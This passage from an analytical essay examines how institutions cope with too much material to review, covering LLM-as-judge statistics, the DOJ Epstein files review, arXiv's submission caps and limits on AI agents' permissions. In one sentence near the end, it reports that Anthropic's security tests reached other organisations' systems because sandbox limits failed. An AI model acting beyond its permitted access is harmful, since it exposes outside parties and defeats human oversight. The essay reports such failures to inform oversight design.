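This is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with an older correction based on estimates of the AI judge's false positive and false negative rates, and find that the newer method gives more precise results. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as people label a random sample. The method corrects only the average, though, not the AI's errors on individual recordings.

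An accurate machine judge can save a lot of human labeling. In simulations in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026), 500 human labels combined with 1,000 machine labels were worth about 1,100 human labels when the machine labels had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth. At a correlation of 0.1, the machine labels added almost nothing.

AI developers often want to judge a new model that is better than any existing judge, and here the possible savings are much smaller. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many machine labels there are. They first show that machine labels can make each human label worth at most

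1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model, so the limit is two.

An example shows why such a judge is of limited help. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The judge rejects 90 of those but also rejects 90 of the 900 correct answers, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is about 0.39, and a developer that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 610.

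The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdict takes the same form.
- People label a uniformly random sample of the answers.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.
- The corrected estimate must be right on average, and the method knows nothing about why the judge errs.

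Dorner and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting the judge give a probability, and the same limit holds for the standard correction. The third assumption is the most important. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, the judge may be much more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. Labelling more of the difficult kinds of question can also help somewhat. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, however, the gain was below a factor of two in nearly every case, and often much smaller. The clear exception was when leading models judged a far weaker one.

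Martinon and colleagues' larger gain doesn't contradict this. A correlation of 0.9 gives a ρ² of 0.81, which is possible only if the judge is better than the model.

Adding more AI judges helps a developer only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to classify pairs of sentences on which people disagree. Together, the 32 models indicated how human opinion was divided on each pair about as well as two to four human labels would. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would do only slightly better.

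This limit on savings may not matter much for human oversight, because the number of labels needed to estimate an average does not grow with the number of answers. 1,000 expert labels may be enough whether the model writes a million answers or a billion. If each label took an hour, eight experts could produce them in about a month. Halving the number of labels would save money, but it would rarely decide whether the check is feasible. Finding experts who can judge the answers at all may be much harder.

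### When to repeat the test

The results go out of date. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if both programs stay the same after the experts have judged the sample, so a software update requires a new test. The volume of material can also change, and so can the time reviewers need, especially if better tools help them find the relevant part of a recording.

The department should set a date to repeat the test, perhaps a year ahead, and also repeat it after any major update. It should record its staffing before it buys the software, so that nobody mistakes the effect of later cuts for proof that people can't do the work. It also has to keep some reviewers working without the software for comparison. And it should write down beforehand what result would make it bring reviewers back.

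### Six million pages in ten weeks

US government lawyers have carried out a review of a size that people often call impossible. A law signed on 19 November 2025 required the Justice Department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender, by 19 December. Reviewers had to decide which documents the law covered and black out anything that could identify a victim.

Even counting the items proved difficult. Groves and Kim (2025) reported 5.2 million files in *DOJ Epstein review swells to 5.2 million files, over 400 attorneys*. A few days later, CBS News' *DOJ says it has over 500 people reviewing millions of pages* put the total at more than two million documents. By then the department had released 12,285 documents, containing about 125,575 pages, and had found that many of the others were copies or near copies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Early releases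 are not a random sample, and anyone who assumed that the remaining documents were as long would have expected over 20 million pages. In a letter to Congress on 30 January, the Department of Justice (2026) put the total at just over six million.

The letter came 72 days after Trump signed the law. More than 500 people had done the first review, 40 specialised lawyers had checked a sample of their work, and the department had published nearly 3.5 million pages. If I assume one minute per page, reviewing all six million pages would take 100,000 hours, or about 33 six-hour working days for 500 people, which is possible within 72 days. Meeting the original deadline would have taken about 830 people working from the first day. These estimates leave out the videos and images in the collection.

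Besides salaries, a fair account of the review's burden would include the cases that lawyers delayed to work on it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* describes a plan to divert 400 lawyers for all or most of their working day. Lawyers in the national security division had to finish two batches of pages a day before returning to their usual work, and some lawyers were frustrated at being kept from prosecuting crimes.

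Reviewers also made many mistakes. Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that, according to victims' lawyers, they missed thousands of redactions and exposed the names of nearly 100 women. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier counted at least 43 named victims, and House Oversight Democrats cited that count in a letter to the attorney general. Michigan Public (2026) reports that readers could identify some women by combining a first name in one document with a surname in another. The department later took down some of the pages.

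Reviewers also hid too much. The House committee described claims that reviewers had blacked out the names of alleged accomplices. The Washington Examiner reports that at least 20 documents were missing because of coding errors, including 16 that reviewers had wrongly marked as duplicates. *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear* (Rye, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the department's instructions, which told reviewers to give each document just one of five tags. One of the tags was "Duplicate", so a single wrong click could keep a document out of the release.

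The department could probably have avoided some of these mistakes without more reviewers. It added victims' names to its guidance during the review, after talking to the victims' lawyers. By then, reviewers had already passed some pages using an incomplete list. If the department had completed more of the list first, it would have had less to recheck. It also left foreign-language pages unpublished because its first reviewers could not tell whether the law covered them. Translators could have determined that, and translation software could at least have sorted the pages.

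The department's checks also show the limits of sampling. For material covered by one court order, New York prosecutors read most of the documents in which a search had found a known victim's name, along with especially sensitive categories, and sampled the rest at random. Sampling is a good way to find common mistakes, which the department passed back to the first reviewers, but it can easily miss rare ones. If "thousands" of missed redactions means 3,000, each on a different page, then about one page in 1,200 had one, and a random check of 300 pages would have had a more than 75% chance of finding none. That error rate would be excellent for many purposes, but it was far too high here because the missed redactions made women's names public.

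The House committee thought reviewers had missed names "presumably due to the speed with which files were being reviewed". The department blamed inconsistencies partly on the volume. Both explanations are plausible, but more time would have made the volume easier to manage. People could read six million pages, but the evidence suggests they couldn't do it well enough in ten weeks under the conditions the department gave them.

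That doesn't show that software would have done better, and the reviewers may have used AI themselves. According to Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), a sworn declaration identified the review software as Everlaw, which offers generative AI tools, but it was unclear whether reviewers had used them. The department could still test whether software does better by mixing the pages it had to correct with a random sample of the others, then giving the same set to software, to fresh reviewers, and to reviewers using the software.

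## What else can be done when there is too much to review?

The Justice Department handled the Epstein files by assigning more than 500 people to review them. The collection was fixed, so every page they read reduced the backlog. Patent offices, police forces and online platforms receive new material all the time, and whether they can hire enough reviewers to keep up depends on how fast it grows.

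### More reviewers and better tools

Organizations can hire more reviewers. They can also give reviewers better tools, such as software that removes duplicates, so that each person gets through more in the same time. Both measures leave the decisions with people. Naito calculated how long such measures are enough when the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose an office is just keeping up, its load grows by 30% a year, and it doubles its staff once. It falls behind again when the load has doubled too, after t years:

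1.3ᵗ = 2

t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693 / 0.262 ≈ 2.6 years

Steady hiring delays a shortage of reviewers but doesn't prevent it. If the load grows by 30% a year, an office that starts with twice the staff it needs would have too few reviewers after 2.6 years without hiring, or after about 4.7 years if it added 15% of its original staff every year. A load that grows by a fixed percentage eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount, however large. To keep up indefinitely, the office's capacity would also have to grow by 30% a year. With hiring alone, an office of 100 reviewers would need almost 1,400 within ten years.

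A permanent cut in load works the same way. If an office cuts its load by 95%, the remainder has to grow twentyfold before the problem returns. At 30% growth a year, that takes ln 20 / ln 1.3, or 11.4 years. The table applies the formula to other growth rates.

| One-off change | Years gained at 15% growth | At 30% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that cut reviewing time by a third | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
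| Twice as many reviewers | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| A 95% cut in load | 21.4 | 11.4 | 4.3 |

Cutting the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles how long each measure delays a backlog. If growth stops, an office that is keeping up will not fall behind.

Naito has not calibrated the model with data from any institution. The model applies where anyone can submit material, so reviewers' capacity doesn't limit the volume. Thirty percent growth for a decade is also a strong assumption. The German unit that checks air passengers had 15% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and its staff grew from 93 to 100 in the eight months to June 2026, so hiring came fairly close to keeping pace. Even where hiring can't keep pace, 2.6 years may be long enough to find something better.

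### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

Police can reduce their workload by collecting less data. Suppose a phone holds 100,000 messages from five years, and an officer needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take 278 hours. If the police copy only the month around the alleged offence, and the messages are spread evenly, reading takes less than five hours. This limit also slows growth in the workload, because a one-month copy doesn't get larger when a phone stores ten years of messages instead of five.

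The drawback is that the police may miss a threat that the suspect sent a year earlier. Defendants can also lose evidence that would help them. The Wisconsin lawyer who found the investigator's remark in 40 hours of police video could use it only because the police had recorded and kept so much.

Shorter retention reduces a different part of the work, which is searching old records. If Germany kept the records of 177 million passengers a year for five years, it would hold about 885 million. Under the six-month limit that the Court of Justice set for most passengers, it would hold about 88 million. Investigators would then have far fewer records to search, and far fewer innocent people would turn up in the results. But the passenger unit's daily work would stay the same, because its software would still screen every record on arrival.

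Early deletion also destroys evidence that nobody yet knows is important. In the *Chatrie* robbery case, the police applied for location data 25 days after the crime, so a two-week retention limit would have left them with none. A police force that quickly deletes its body-camera video may erase footage of a beating before the victim finds a lawyer.

### Limiting what people may submit

An institution that receives material from the public can instead limit how much each person sends. But it is hard to choose what to turn away without reading it. Staff who make that choice use up the time the limit was meant to save, and leaving it to software automates the judgment.

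Naito's answer is to use only features that a computer can count. For patents, these could be the number of claims (the statements of what the patent would protect), the length of the description and the number of works cited. The system divides each count by the typical count from a fixed earlier period, treats anything below one as one, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the usual number of all three scores

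2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Ordinary applications go straight to the reviewers, up to an allowance for each applicant. Applicants must pay before the reviewers see anything above the allowance or a set score. The institution also caps its reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week.

Naito argues that the institution should require time from a person whose identity it has checked, rather than a fee, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out everyone else. In his example, the applicant waits at an office for two hours times a multiplier, which is the application's score divided by the threshold score. If the threshold were four, the application above would have a multiplier of two and require a four-hour wait. He doesn't recommend this system as it stands, and includes it only to show that one is possible. It would be hardest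 on people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, while a company could pay others to wait. It would also deter only low-value submissions. If an application is worth $10,000, waiting costs $30 an hour and the multiplier is two, the two-hour base would have to be raised to more than 166 hours to deter the applicant.

Patent offices already charge for some of these features, with mixed results. After the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. In the United States, where extra claims cost money but extra length is effectively free, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. The US patent office went further in 2007 and capped the number of claims an applicant could make as of right, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge. Language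 models make it easier for applicants to adjust to fees and caps, since they can rewrite a document to fit almost any set of limits.

In Naito's simulations, more staff and better tools alone typically fail in the fifth year, and the full scheme lasts until the eighth. These results depend on the ranges he assumed and are not forecasts. If applicants learn to get around the scoring within about six years, the scheme outlasts hiring in fewer than half of the simulations. The limit on the number of submissions is the more reliable part, and would be enough by itself if the review time per submission did not increase.

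The cap on hours protects reviewers from overload but can't prevent the queue from growing. In the typical simulation, half of the demand still exceeds capacity after ten years, so some people have to wait or go without a review. Under hiring and tools alone, the figure is 82%. Naito would let applicants keep their original filing date, which protects an inventor against a later rival but doesn't give anyone a faster decision.

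### What happened when arXiv limited submissions?

The largest recent experiment with such limits is at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, growth of about 40% a year. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. At that rate, doubling the number of moderators would offset about two years of growth.

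Gault (2026) describes the restrictions that arXiv introduced in response.

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must already have passed peer review |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
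| October 2026 | Each person may submit only two papers a month |

The first rule, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), shifts some of the work to the journals and conferences that must now review these papers first. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) objects that the rule also brings in the biases of peer review, which a preprint server can otherwise avoid. The rule affects some subjects more than others, since *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that review articles were more common among computer science papers on topics such as education, political science and safety research.

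The endorsement rule has the clearest measured effect. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, estimates that it reduced the number of new authors by about 13%. Physics, where most researchers have many co-authors, was largely unaffected, but in fields where they have few, such as economics, nearly half of the expected newcomers did not appear. The rule therefore selected people partly by whom they knew. A comparison with a biology server suggests that many of the missing newcomers posted their work elsewhere, so the rule may have moved part of the reviewing load to other servers. Wang measured new authors relative to total submissions, so a surge in papers from established authors could explain some of the fall.

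CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Looking for such evidence takes up moderators' time. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

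The monthly cap comes closest to Naito's proposal, because applying it requires no judgment of content. In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the cap, but one month is too short to tell.

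A limit of two papers each may have only a small effect on the total. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who had an AI agent do much of the analysis, found that mathematics papers without a computer science listing had more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203. Two-thirds of the increase came from a larger number of authors, and the limit doesn't affect new authors who submit one paper each. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large teams can take turns submitting, as the physics blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

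The cap may still help moderators. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This is compatible with Contaldi's finding, because a few bad papers can take longer to handle than many good ones. The cap also discourages authors from splitting one study into several thin papers. Moderators' hours and the delay before a paper appears would therefore be better measures of the cap's effect than the number of submissions.

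Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, used a blunter measure and turned away most papers about AI models, good and bad, for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says this was partly to relieve its moderators and partly to allow time to write a policy.

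### Giving AI agents fewer permissions

Developers and users have more control over how much review AI agents require, because they decide what an agent can do. If a company's agent can read invoices but has no means of paying them, nobody has to review its payments, whether it handles ten invoices a day or ten thousand. A person has to make the payments instead.

A sandbox is a less complete solution. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, but the number of remaining requests still grows as the agent does more work. If the number of actions agents take doubled every year, requests would return to their old level after about 2.6 years.

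A company can also make actions reversible. An agent that works on a copy of a database can make a thousand changes without approval, and a person can review the final result before it replaces the original. This saves time only if the result is easier to judge than the steps. A reviewer comparing the two versions can easily spot a deleted table but may miss a subtle error in one of 50,000 prices.

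Limits also fail if they are stated but not in place, as when a mistaken internet connection let Anthropic's security tests reach other organisations' systems. Users may also remove limits that get in their way, as many did with Claude Code's permission checks.

### When waiting does serious harm

An abused child can't wait another month for review the way a patent applicant usually can. In 2025 about one in 400 reports to the CyberTipline was urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. If the tipline had turned away half of its reports at random to relieve the police, it would have lost about 26,500 of these urgent reports. Selecting reports by countable features would not help much, because the number of files in a report is a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. Naito proposes a priority lane for urgent cases, identified by the formal type of proceeding, but abuse reports have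 no reliable equivalent. If companies could mark their own reports as urgent, cautious companies would probably mark nearly all of theirs.

Collecting less is also riskier here, because the reports lost when EU law stopped voluntary scanning probably included some real cases. The remedies that suit this work improve reports without reducing what companies find. Companies can bundle copies of a viral video into one report, add the location information that police need, and have people confirm hits before reporting them, as Amazon now does. Confirmation takes time, so a company should report immediate danger first and check the details afterwards.

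During an attack, even a short review queue can be too long. A platform could slow down uploads from new accounts. This would hold back copies of a terrorist's video without judging any of them, but it would also delay a witness trying to warn people. More moderators alone would not have been enough after the Christchurch attack. At two minutes per copy, about 8,300 people could have judged the 1.5 million copies that users uploaded in the first day, but only if software had first picked those copies out from everything else on Facebook.
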